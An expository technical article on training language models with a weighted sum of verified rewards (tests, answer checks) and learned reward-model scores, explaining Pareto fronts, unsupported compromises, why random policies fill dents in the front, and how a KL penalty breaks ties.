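# Weighted sums of learned and verified rewards in language model training, and what they miss

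## Learned rewards, verified rewards and how they are added

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write working code. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, some procedure gives the response a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward is usually learned or verified. A learned reward is a score from a second model, the reward model, which developers train to predict which responses people prefer. A verified reward is the result of a check that a program can run, such as comparing an answer with a known answer or running unit tests (short programs that test whether code gives the expected output). Many developers want to use both, and a common way to combine them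 is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results.

Some notation is necessary. The prompt x is the text the model receives, and the response y is what it writes back. A language model has no single fixed response to a prompt. It gives every possible response a probability, π(y | x), and draws one at random. Seen this way the model is a policy, which is the usual word in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. The expected reward of a policy is its average reward over the training prompts and over the responses it might draw:

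J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the objective this way for learned and verified rewards alike; only the function r changes. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out how much simpler this is than most reinforcement learning. A robot takes a long chain of actions, each of which changes its situation. A language model in the standard set-up takes one action, the whole response, and gets one score for it. (Training on conversations with several turns can depart from this.)

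### Learned rewards

A learned reward starts from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe. The reward model, normally a language model altered to output a single number, has to turn these choices into scores. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

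P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a person picks each one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Fitting the model means minimizing −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the recorded choices, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

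OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic example of training with a learned reward. As described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its developers paid labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time. A learned reward is therefore an estimate of what a typical labeler would choose, and the choices it is trained on are noisy.

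The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any term f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and it changes every policy's average reward in the training objective by the same amount.

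This means that the zero point of a learned reward is a convention and that comparing scores across prompts is risky. InstructGPT's developers shifted their reward scores so that responses written by labelers averaged zero, which added no information about the responses. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. A reward model fitted to this dataset may give a poem 4 and a sorting function 2, but the data provides no evidence that the poem is better.

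### Verified rewards

In its simplest form, a verified reward is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for mathematics problems in which a program extracts the final answer, simplifies it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. Some checks give partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the response must name Paris, avoid the word "travel" and contain exactly three bullet points. A response that meets two of them gets 2/3. (The paper uses a language model to judge the items, which brings its reward closer to a learned one, but a short script could check all three.) Unlike a learned score, a verified reward of 1 means on every prompt that the response passed.

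Unit tests try only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a program can pass them and still be wrong on the rest, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training code models, in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so these errors do not average out over training as random noise would. Answer matching has a similar gap, because a checker that looks only at the final answer accepts a correct number reached through a faulty derivation. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers in mathematics and engineering, includes a set of such cases.

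The check is also not designed to measure some qualities, such as clarity and tone in prose. For code, the evaluation group METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI models. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for code that did not solve the problem or that broke something else, so part of the gap comes from the coverage problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally could. Newer models have not closed the gap, at least for security. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that leading coding agents still wrote working but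 insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects.

Checks also reject some correct answers. Tao and colleagues measured this on 750 responses from three models to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are awkward to compare automatically. One strict checker accepted almost no wrong answers, but only 10.1% of the right ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and no wrong ones. A reward model built for mathematics accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones, when any score of at least 1 counted as acceptance.

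### Why developers want both

Those figures are the main reason to use the two together, since the check is strict but narrow and the reward model is broad but easily fooled. The learned score also helps with the many training algorithms that compare several responses to one prompt. If all the responses pass or all fail, a pass/fail reward gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, but a learned score still distinguishes between them.

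Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained only on mathematics, with verified rewards, scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in chat and creative writing than comparable models the team trained with a reward model on everyday requests. This shows that skill at checkable problems does not carry over to chat and creative writing by itself. The two groups differed in their training prompts as well as their rewards, so the result does not show that verified rewards damage a model's prose.

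*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows the reverse weakness. It tested reward models on pairs of responses in which one met every constraint in the prompt and the other broke exactly one. ArmoRM, the paper's base reward model, scored the right response higher 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding separate checks to its score, including scripts that test constraints such as length and keywords, raised that figure to 78.0%.

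### The weighted sum

Peng and colleagues combined the scores by plain addition, and *Veri-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to verify claims, describes the linear weighted sum as the choice of many studies. With one reward of each kind it is

R(x, y) = w_v r_v(x, y) + w_p r_p(x, y)

where r_v is the verified reward, r_p is the learned reward (p for preference), and w_v and w_p are non-negative weights that the developer picks. Peng and colleagues set all of theirs to 1.0.

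Passing the check adds as much to the total reward as w_v / w_p points of learned reward. If both weights are 1 and the learned reward is a raw Bradley–Terry score, a response that fails the check beats one that passes whenever its learned score is more than one point higher. A one-point lead means the reward model predicts that about 73% of people would prefer the failing response. A developer who wants the failing response to win only when that predicted share is above 99% needs a ratio of about 4.6.

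The rate is also fixed across prompts and throughout training, so it is the same for a drug dosage as for the syllable count of a limerick. Peng and colleagues mention that the weights could instead vary with the prompt, but leave that for later work. In practice, some training algorithms change the rate without anyone choosing to, for example through group normalization, which rescales the rewards of several responses to one prompt before each update.

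The arbitrary zero point of the learned reward does no harm here, because shifting it changes the total equally for every response to a prompt. The scale does matter, because switching to a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely, without changing the weights, has the same effect as doubling w_p.

Training seldom maximizes R by itself. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the one it started from, which is written π_ref:

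maximize E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves it less freedom to pursue reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is therefore one defense against overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) notes that it is common with verified rewards too. The penalty also makes the absolute size of the two reward weights matter, where otherwise only their ratio would. Multiplying both weights by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten.

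A model can train on both kinds of reward without adding them together. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward system for a model that handles images and text. It uses correctness checks for tasks with a known answer, and preference models with some extra rules for open-ended prompts. Lambert's textbook describes the last reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as a similar mixture of reasoning problems with verified rewards and general preference training with reward models. When rewards are split this way, a response cannot make up for a failed check by being pleasant to read. The two rewards still compete across prompts, because one network has to handle both kinds of prompt, and the share of each kind in the training data acts as a rough weight. The exchange rate described above applies only where both rewards are given to the same response.

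### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no exchange rate. One response dominates another if it scores at least as high on both rewards and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates, so that moving from one of them to any other means giving up something on one reward to gain on the other. Take four invented responses to a request for a short article with ten requirements that a script can check:

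| Response | Share of requirements met (r_v) | Learned reward (r_p) | Sum with w_v = 1, w_p = 1 | Sum with w_v = 3, w_p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets everything, stiff prose | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B: meets most, decent prose | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| C: meets fewer, duller prose | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| D: ignores most, excellent prose | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

B dominates C, so nobody who cares about these two scores alone has a reason to choose C. A, B and D make up the front, and choosing among them is a matter of priorities. (With a strict pass/fail check the front is much smaller. It holds at most two different pairs of scores, the best learned reward among the responses that pass and the best among those that fail.)

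D scores highest with equal weights, and A scores highest when the weight on the check is tripled. B comes second both times, although nothing dominates it and many editors would pick it. A point on the front is called a supported point if it is best for some choice of non-negative weights. No such choice puts B first, so B is not a supported point.

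## What weighted sums can and cannot find

Response B loses at every choice of weights because of where its scores lie relative to those of A and D. The geometry behind this is much older than language models. It comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and scheduling, where conflicting goals are routine. Ehrgott (2007), in *Multiobjective Optimization Theory*, gives two examples. A radiotherapy plan should deliver enough radiation to the tumour and as little as possible to the organs around it. An airline wants cheap crew schedules, but the cheapest ones have tight connections, so one late flight delays the next. Planners can turn such a problem into an ordinary one by optimizing a weighted sum of the goals, then solve it again with other weights to see what else is available. (Most of this literature minimizes costs. Rewards are things to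 maximize, so the results appear here in mirror image.)

### The sliding line

Take two rewards and plot every available option as a point, with its first reward z₁ on the horizontal axis and its second reward z₂ on the vertical axis. These points form the attainable set. For given weights, all points with the same weighted sum c lie on one straight line:

w₁ z₁ + w₂ z₂ = c

The line has slope −w₁/w₂. Changing the weights tilts it, and raising c slides it outward without changing its slope. Maximizing the weighted sum means sliding the line as far outward as possible while it still touches the attainable set. The points it touches there are the best options for those weights. *Optimization Toolbox*, a guide to a MATLAB package, shows the same picture for costs.

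Suppose a developer scores three coding answers by the share of tests each passes and by a learned score scaled from 0 to 1. The test score has weight w and the learned score has weight 1 − w.

| Answer | Share of tests passed | Learned score | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

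Neither A nor B dominates C, since A has a lower learned score than C and B passes fewer tests. But A's weighted sum is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which equals 0.4 for every w. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C's sum is always at least 0.1 below the higher of the other two.

On the diagram, the segment from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both scores. *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) gives the general form of this test. An option in a finite set has no weights that favour it if and only if some weighted average of other Pareto-optimal options beats it on every objective. The average of A and B is a point on the diagram, not a fourth answer, although a coin toss between them would achieve its scores in expectation.

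The test also explains the article example in the previous section. The segment from A (1.0, 0.0) to D (0.2, 1.8) passes through (0.7, 0.675), and B, at (0.7, 0.5), is below it. With a learned reward of 0.7 instead of 0.5, B would have won for some weights.

In the coding example, a developer will not get C at any setting of w, however finely they tune it around 0.5. B wins below 0.5, A wins above it, and the two tie at 0.5. As w crosses 0.5, the result jumps from no tests passed to all tests passed.

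A weighted sum can miss a point on the Pareto front only if the front has at least two other points. With one strict pass/fail check and one learned score, the front has at most two points in total. The problem can therefore arise only if the check gives partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, or if there are more than two rewards.

### When weights can find every point

Ehrgott distinguishes two desirable properties of methods like this. A method is correct if every option it returns is Pareto-optimal, and complete if it can return every Pareto-optimal option. The weighted sum is correct when both weights are positive, because any option that dominated the winner would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the winner is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if no other option ties with it. For example, when the learned score has zero weight, an answer with verified and learned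 scores of (1, 0) ties with one that has (1, 0.3), even though the second dominates the first.

Whether weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal option depends on the shape of the attainable set. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. Suppose we add to the attainable set every point that some attainable option dominates, which fills in the area below and to the left. If the filled-in set is convex, every Pareto-optimal option has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights. This is because the front bulges outward, so we can draw a straight line through any point on it that leaves the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

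If the front has a dent, a line through the bottom of the dent cuts through the set elsewhere, and the options beyond the line have a higher sum. Whatever the weights, as Greenstreet, in *Issues with Weighted Sum Approach*, puts it for costs, the line hits one edge of the dent before it hits anything between them. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for the same limit. (They minimize, so the favourable case in their paper is a convex Pareto curve, which corresponds to a front that bulges outward here.)

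A dent can take up nearly the whole front. If the front is the curve √z₁ + √z₂ = 1, for example, it bends inward all the way from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Maximizing a weighted sum then leads to one of these two ends, whatever the weights, and misses the infinitely many compromises between them, such as (0.25, 0.25).

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. If C had scored 0.6 on both rewards, the attainable set would still be three separate points, and its filled-in version would be a staircase shape, which is not convex. Each answer would still win for some weights, and C would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

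### Proper efficiency

The classic theorem is about a slightly smaller class of options. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a RAND memorandum that became a journal article in 1968, calls Pareto-optimal options efficient and singles out some of them as anomalous. At an anomalous option, one can gain on one reward at almost no cost to the others, and there is no limit to how good the exchange rate gets. Geoffrion calls an efficient option x* properly efficient if there is a finite number M with the following property. Whenever another option x is better on some reward i, there is at least one reward j on which x is worse and for which

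( fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x*) ) / ( fⱼ(x*) − fⱼ(x) ) ≤ M

The numerator is the gain on reward i from switching from x* to x, and the denominator is the loss on reward j. With two rewards, the condition means that no alternative gains more than M units on one reward for each unit it loses on the other.

Geoffrion proves that any option that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is properly efficient, whatever the shape of the set. For two rewards, suppose x* maximizes the sum, and x scores g higher than x* on reward i and l lower on reward j. The sum cannot be higher at x, so wᵢg − wⱼl ≤ 0, which means g/l ≤ wⱼ/wᵢ. The larger of the two weight ratios therefore serves as M, the bound that proper efficiency requires.

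Conversely, each properly efficient option is best for some strictly positive weights, provided that the set of options is convex and every reward is concave. Under a concave reward, an option halfway between two others earns at least the average of their rewards. If the rewards are also continuous and the set of options is closed, the scores of every remaining efficient option are the limit of scores from options that are best for some strictly positive weights.

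The memorandum gives an example of such a limit. Let x be any number from 0 upward, with rewards f₁ = x² and f₂ = −x³. Every x is efficient, because a larger x gives more of f₁ and less of f₂. A step from 0 to x gains x² and loses x³, so the gain is 1/x times the loss. This ratio is 100 for a step of 0.01 and 1,000 for a step of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the step shrinks, so x = 0 is not properly efficient. The weighted sum w₁x² − w₂x³ is highest at x = 2w₁/(3w₂). A planner can get as close to x = 0 as desired by making w₁ small, but reaches it only by setting w₁ to exactly zero.

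Ehrgott gives a more extreme case, which in terms of rewards is the curve (t, 1/t) for all t above 0. Every point on it is Pareto-optimal, but none is properly efficient. The weighted sum has no maximum, because it grows without limit as t does. Scores that run from 0 to 1 rule out this case. A finite list of options rules out all such anomalies, because it has only finitely many gain-to-loss ratios and the largest can serve as M. Dents are therefore the only reason a weighted sum misses a Pareto-optimal option in a finite list.

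### Supported and unsupported points

In the coding example, A and B are supported points. C is unsupported because it is Pareto-optimal but no non-negative weights make it win. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, found several definitions of "supported" in the literature, sometimes within a single publication. The definitions agree for linear problems but can give different sets of points for other problems.

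Much of the disagreement over which options count as supported is about whether weights can be zero. Könen and Stiglmayr propose calling an option supported only if it maximizes the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights, and weakly supported if it does so for weights that may include zeros. All other options are unsupported. The definition used here, like Neussel and Stein's, allows zeros, so it includes the weakly supported options.

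With two rewards and a finite list of answers, positive weights can find every Pareto-optimal answer that can be found by setting a weight to zero. A Pareto-optimal answer that wins when only the tests count has the highest learned score among the answers tied with it, so it also wins when the learned score has a very small weight. With three rewards, positive weights can miss such an answer. Suppose a developer adds a reward for brevity, and three answers score (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) on tests, learned score and brevity. The third answer is long, but neither of the others dominates it. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, all three tie at 0.5, so the long answer is weakly supported. If brevity has any positive weight, one of the short answers beats it, so a developer who never sets a weight to zero will not find it.

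The distinction also affects how hard the points are to compute. For minimum-cost flow problems, which seek the cheapest way to send goods through a network, Könen and Stiglmayr report that an algorithm can list the supported options in time that grows reasonably with the length of the list. No such algorithm exists for the weakly supported ones unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

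How much a weighted sum misses depends on the problem. Könen and Stiglmayr note that in combinatorial problems, such as choosing which items to pack or which worker gets which job, unsupported points typically outnumber supported ones. They also cite a 2024 computational study by Sayin of packing and assignment problems, in which the supported points alone gave a high-quality representation of the whole front. A planner who wants a general picture of the trade-off may therefore lose little by ignoring the unsupported points, but one who wants a particular compromise might not find it among the supported ones.

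### Weights as statements of preference

Even when every point is supported, evenly spaced weights can produce unevenly spaced solutions, a frequent complaint that Das and Dennis examined. This happens because the weights set the slope of the line, and the line touches the front where the front has the same slope. On a nearly straight stretch, the front's slope hardly changes, so a tiny change in the weights moves the solution a long way. Around a sharp bend, a wide range of weights leads to almost the same solution.

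Take a front that bulges outward only slightly, z₂ = 1 − z₁^1.2, with z₁ the share of tests passed and z₂ the learned score. Every point on it is supported. Eleven evenly spaced weights on the tests, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, give these results:

| Weight on tests | Share of tests passed | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 (four settings) | below 0.01 | above 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
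| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 (five settings) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only one of the eleven settings gives a real compromise. All results between 20% and 80% of tests passed come from weights between 0.465 and 0.534, so a developer who tries a coarse grid of weights could easily conclude that no compromise exists. In an MIT lecture on design optimization, de Weck and Willcox list this uneven spread first among the method's drawbacks. They recommend looking at normal-boundary intersection, a later method by Das and Dennis that spreads its solutions much more evenly. If the front has a deep enough dent, however, some of those solutions may not be Pareto-optimal.

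The same table shows why weights are a poor way to state a preference in advance. Someone who thinks that tests matter somewhat more than style might well choose weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On this front, those weights select an answer that passes every test and has the lowest possible learned score. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, where z₁² + z₂² = 1, they select a balanced answer with scores of about 0.83 and 0.55. The results differ only because the available answers differ. *Optimization Toolbox* warns that weights need not correspond to the relative importance of the objectives.

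The weights set a fixed exchange rate between the two rewards. With a weight of 0.6 on tests passed and 0.4 on the learned score, 0.03 of learned score trades for 0.02 of tests passed. Few people know what rate they want before they have seen the available options, and the rate they want may well change as the scores change. An editor might give up a lot of style to get from no tests passed to half, and very little to get from 95% to 100%.

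Some reasonable preferences don't correspond to any weights. A developer who judges each coding answer by the lower of its two scores ranks C above both A and B. No weighted sum gives that ranking, but other ways of combining scores do. Chebyshev scalarization, for example, judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015) note in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* that it can reach every Pareto-optimal point with suitable weights.

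Weights work better as a way to search. A planner can try many settings, look at the solutions and choose one without assuming that the weights mean anything. This requires one optimization per setting and still misses the unsupported points.

### Transforming the rewards

Whether a point is supported depends on how the scores are measured. Replacing each score with an increasing function of itself keeps the options in the same order on that score, so the same options remain Pareto-optimal. However, their points move on the diagram, and a dent in the front can disappear. Multiplying a score by a positive constant changes which weights find a point, but not whether any weights do.

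Squaring each answer's shortfalls from a perfect score of 1 makes C supported. A has shortfalls (0, 1), B has (1, 0) and C has (0.6, 0.6), and a smaller weighted sum is better. Before squaring, C's sum is 0.6 and either A or B always has 0.5 or less, so C never wins. Squaring leaves A's and B's shortfalls unchanged but reduces C's to 0.36 each, so C wins for any w between 0.36 and 0.64. Any power above about 1.36 also makes C supported, because it brings C's sum below 0.5.

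Squaring the shortfalls works because the exchange rate between scores is no longer fixed. The value of a small improvement on one score is now proportional to its remaining shortfall, so improving a bad score counts for more than improving a good one. On the original diagram, the points with equal sums now form a curve around the perfect score, which can reach into a dent that a straight line would miss. Higher powers bend the curve more sharply, bringing it closer to a right-angled corner.

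Neussel and Stein work out which transformations are safe, meaning they never make a supported point unsupported. Among smooth increasing transformations that treat each objective separately, the safe ones for costs are exactly the convex ones, such as powers of 1 or more of a positive cost. For rewards, the safe ones are the concave ones, those with diminishing returns. Replacing C's rewards of 0.4 with their square roots, about 0.63, also makes it a winner. Squaring rewards, however, can make a supported answer unsupported. An answer that scores 0.6 on both rewards is supported, but after squaring it scores 0.36 on both and loses to A or B at every weight. A developer who squares a reward to emphasize high scores may therefore lose compromises that the plain sum would have found.

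A safe transformation keeps the supported points but doesn't necessarily add new ones. For finite sets, earlier work by White showed that raising the costs to a high enough power makes every Pareto-optimal point supported. The theorem requires strictly positive costs, so one measures shortfalls from a target slightly better than perfect, and C still wins with this change. Older results for continuous problems assumed a smooth front, which excludes even simple linear problems, because their fronts usually have corners. Neussel and Stein drop that assumption and prove that a high enough power makes a given point supported if the set of options is a bounded region with flat sides, the point is properly efficient, no other option matches it on every objective, and a condition on curvature holds. Their follow-up, *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization* (2026),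 extends the result to regions with curved sides.

However, someone has to choose the power. White's result includes a formula for it when the set of options is finite, but in the worst case the formula takes as many calculations as finding the whole front by comparing the options in pairs, about two million for 1,000 options and two objectives. With that much calculation, one could find the front and pick from it directly. The follow-up paper offers a method that takes less calculation, for a planner who can name the worst gain-to-loss ratio they would tolerate, the M in Geoffrion's definition. From M and a margin of error, the method computes a power high enough to get close to every option within the limit. The planner still has to find the weights that lead to the option they want.

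## Does the limit apply to language models?

Papers on language model training often cite non-convex regions of the Pareto front as a reason to avoid weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), which proposes changing the weights during training, states that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex fronts. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, likewise write that weighted sums cannot recover policies in the non-convex regions of a front.

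Both statements are true of any front with a dent, but a language model's front may not have one. In the examples so far, every option was a single answer with fixed scores. Reinforcement learning instead chooses a policy that samples answers at random, and scores it by its average rewards. These averages can fill a dent completely.

### Random policies fill the dents

The expected reward vector of a policy lists its average score on each reward separately:

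J(π) = ( E[ r_v(x, y) ], E[ r_p(x, y) ] )

Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ and a number t between 0 and 1. Define a third policy that gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = t π₁(y | x) + (1 − t) π₂(y | x)

An expected reward is a sum of scores multiplied by their probabilities, so the third policy's expected reward vector is t J(π₁) + (1 − t) J(π₂). As t goes from 0 to 1, this vector moves along the straight segment from J(π₂) to J(π₁), so every point between two attainable vectors is also attainable. The attainable set is therefore convex.

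In the coding example, answers A, B and C scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on tests passed and learned score, and no weights made C win. A policy that writes A half the time and B the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both rewards. So although C is Pareto-optimal among the three answers, a policy that always writes C is not Pareto-optimal among policies. If only averages matter, nothing is lost when a weighted sum never selects C. Similarly, in the article example, a policy that writes A with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8 matches B on the requirements and beats it on the learned reward.

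If the attainable set is convex, the result from the previous section implies that every Pareto-optimal expected reward vector maximizes the weighted sum for some non-negative weights.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the set has flat sides and finitely many corners when there are finitely many situations and actions. A language model with a maximum response length and a fixed list of prompts meets this condition. They also prove that strictly positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Geoffrion's anomalous options, where the exchange rate improves without limit, do not occur on such a set.

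Researchers in reinforcement learning knew a version of this result long before the current alignment papers. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) discuss policies that choose one of several deterministic policies at the start, with fixed probabilities, and then follow it. Their example is much like A, B and C, with three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An even mix of the first two averages (1.5, 1.5), which is better than the third on both rewards. They conclude that a planner needs the whole Pareto front of deterministic policies only when policies must be deterministic and the user's preferences might not fit a weighted sum. Otherwise, a best policy for every choice of weights is enough, because mixtures of these policies supply the rest.

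The attainable set is also convex in the harder case where an agent has to randomize afresh in every situation it reaches, rather than toss one coin at the start and remember the result. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and showed that every Pareto-optimal value is best for some non-negative weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set could have an irregular shape in this case.

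For a language model, the two ways of randomizing are equivalent. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each token can depend on everything written so far. If the model starts with the first words of answer A, it can go on to finish A. Suitable next-token probabilities can therefore produce any distribution over whole responses, including an even mix of A and B.

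Whether such a mix is acceptable depends on the use. Half the users get code that passes no tests, and the average does not show whether any one response does well on both rewards. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. Someone who wants every answer to be tolerable might well prefer C, but that preference is about individual responses, which the expected reward vector does not record.

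### Ties and jumps

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for every compromise. It does not guarantee that training with those weights will produce the compromise. Suppose a policy writes A with probability p and B otherwise, and the tests have weight w. Its weighted sum is

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

At w = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for every p, so the even mix ties for best with "always A", "always B" and every other mix, and the reward does not steer training toward any of them. The whole flat stretch of the front corresponds to this one value of w. If w is even slightly higher or lower, the only best policy is "always A" or "always B".

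Lu and colleagues give an example with two situations and two possible actions in each, so there are four deterministic policies. Starting from the first situation, these are their total rewards, with later rewards discounted:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Weights on the first reward that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.5 | 0 to 1/6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8 | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 2 | 1/2 to 1 |
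| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | none |

Policy 4 is the counterpart of C. None of the other three policies dominates it, but a mix of policies 2 and 3 does. Policies 1, 2 and 3 are the corners of the front. Any compromise between neighbouring corners requires a weight of exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2. A developer does not know these values in advance, and a tiny error in the weight makes the algorithm return a corner instead. Even at the exact weight, all policies on the flat stretch between the two corners score equally, so the algorithm may return any of them.

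Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, because with a single reward at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Lu and colleagues blame this preference and the instability, rather than the weighted sum itself, for the failure of many weighted-sum algorithms to find a varied set of compromises.

Training on many prompts makes the average scores change more gradually with w, provided the model can treat each prompt separately. Suppose a second prompt has two good answers, which score (1, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.8). The first answer scores 0.5 higher on tests and 0.2 lower on the learned score, so it wins when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29, while the best answer to the first prompt changes at 0.5. With thousands of prompts, each switching at its own weight, a small change in w alters the answers to only a few of them, so the averages move in small steps.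 On each prompt, however, the best policy still switches abruptly from always writing one answer to always writing another.

Qiu and colleagues recommend Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, because different weights then lead to different points on a flat stretch. In the coding example, with an ideal of (1, 1), a weight of w on the tests selects the policy that writes A with probability w. This works only if the shortfalls are measured on the policy's average rewards. With equal weights, the even mix of A and B has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25, so it beats C, which has 0.3. If each answer is scored separately, C wins, because A and B each have 0.5. A developer therefore cannot score each response this way and pass the result to a standard training algorithm. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm instead shifts a second set of weights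 during training towards whichever reward has the largest weighted shortfall.

### How a KL penalty breaks the ties

The KL penalty that developers usually subtract from the weighted sum, as a cost for moving away from the starting policy, also removes the ties. For a single prompt, write R(y) for the weighted sum w·r(y) of response y. The developer maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

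over all policies π, where π_ref is the starting policy and both sums run over all responses. To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( R(y) / β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( R(y) / β )

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of R(y) in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

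β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive for every other policy, so π* is the only optimum. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives the same formula for a weighted sum of two rewards.

Take the coding example with equal weights, β = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes A, B and C equally often. The weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by β gives 5, 5 and 4, and the exponentials are about 148.4, 148.4 and 54.6. These add up to 351.4, so the trained policy writes A with probability 0.42, B with probability 0.42 and C with probability 0.16. Other weights give these results:

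| Weight on tests | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average share of tests passed | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

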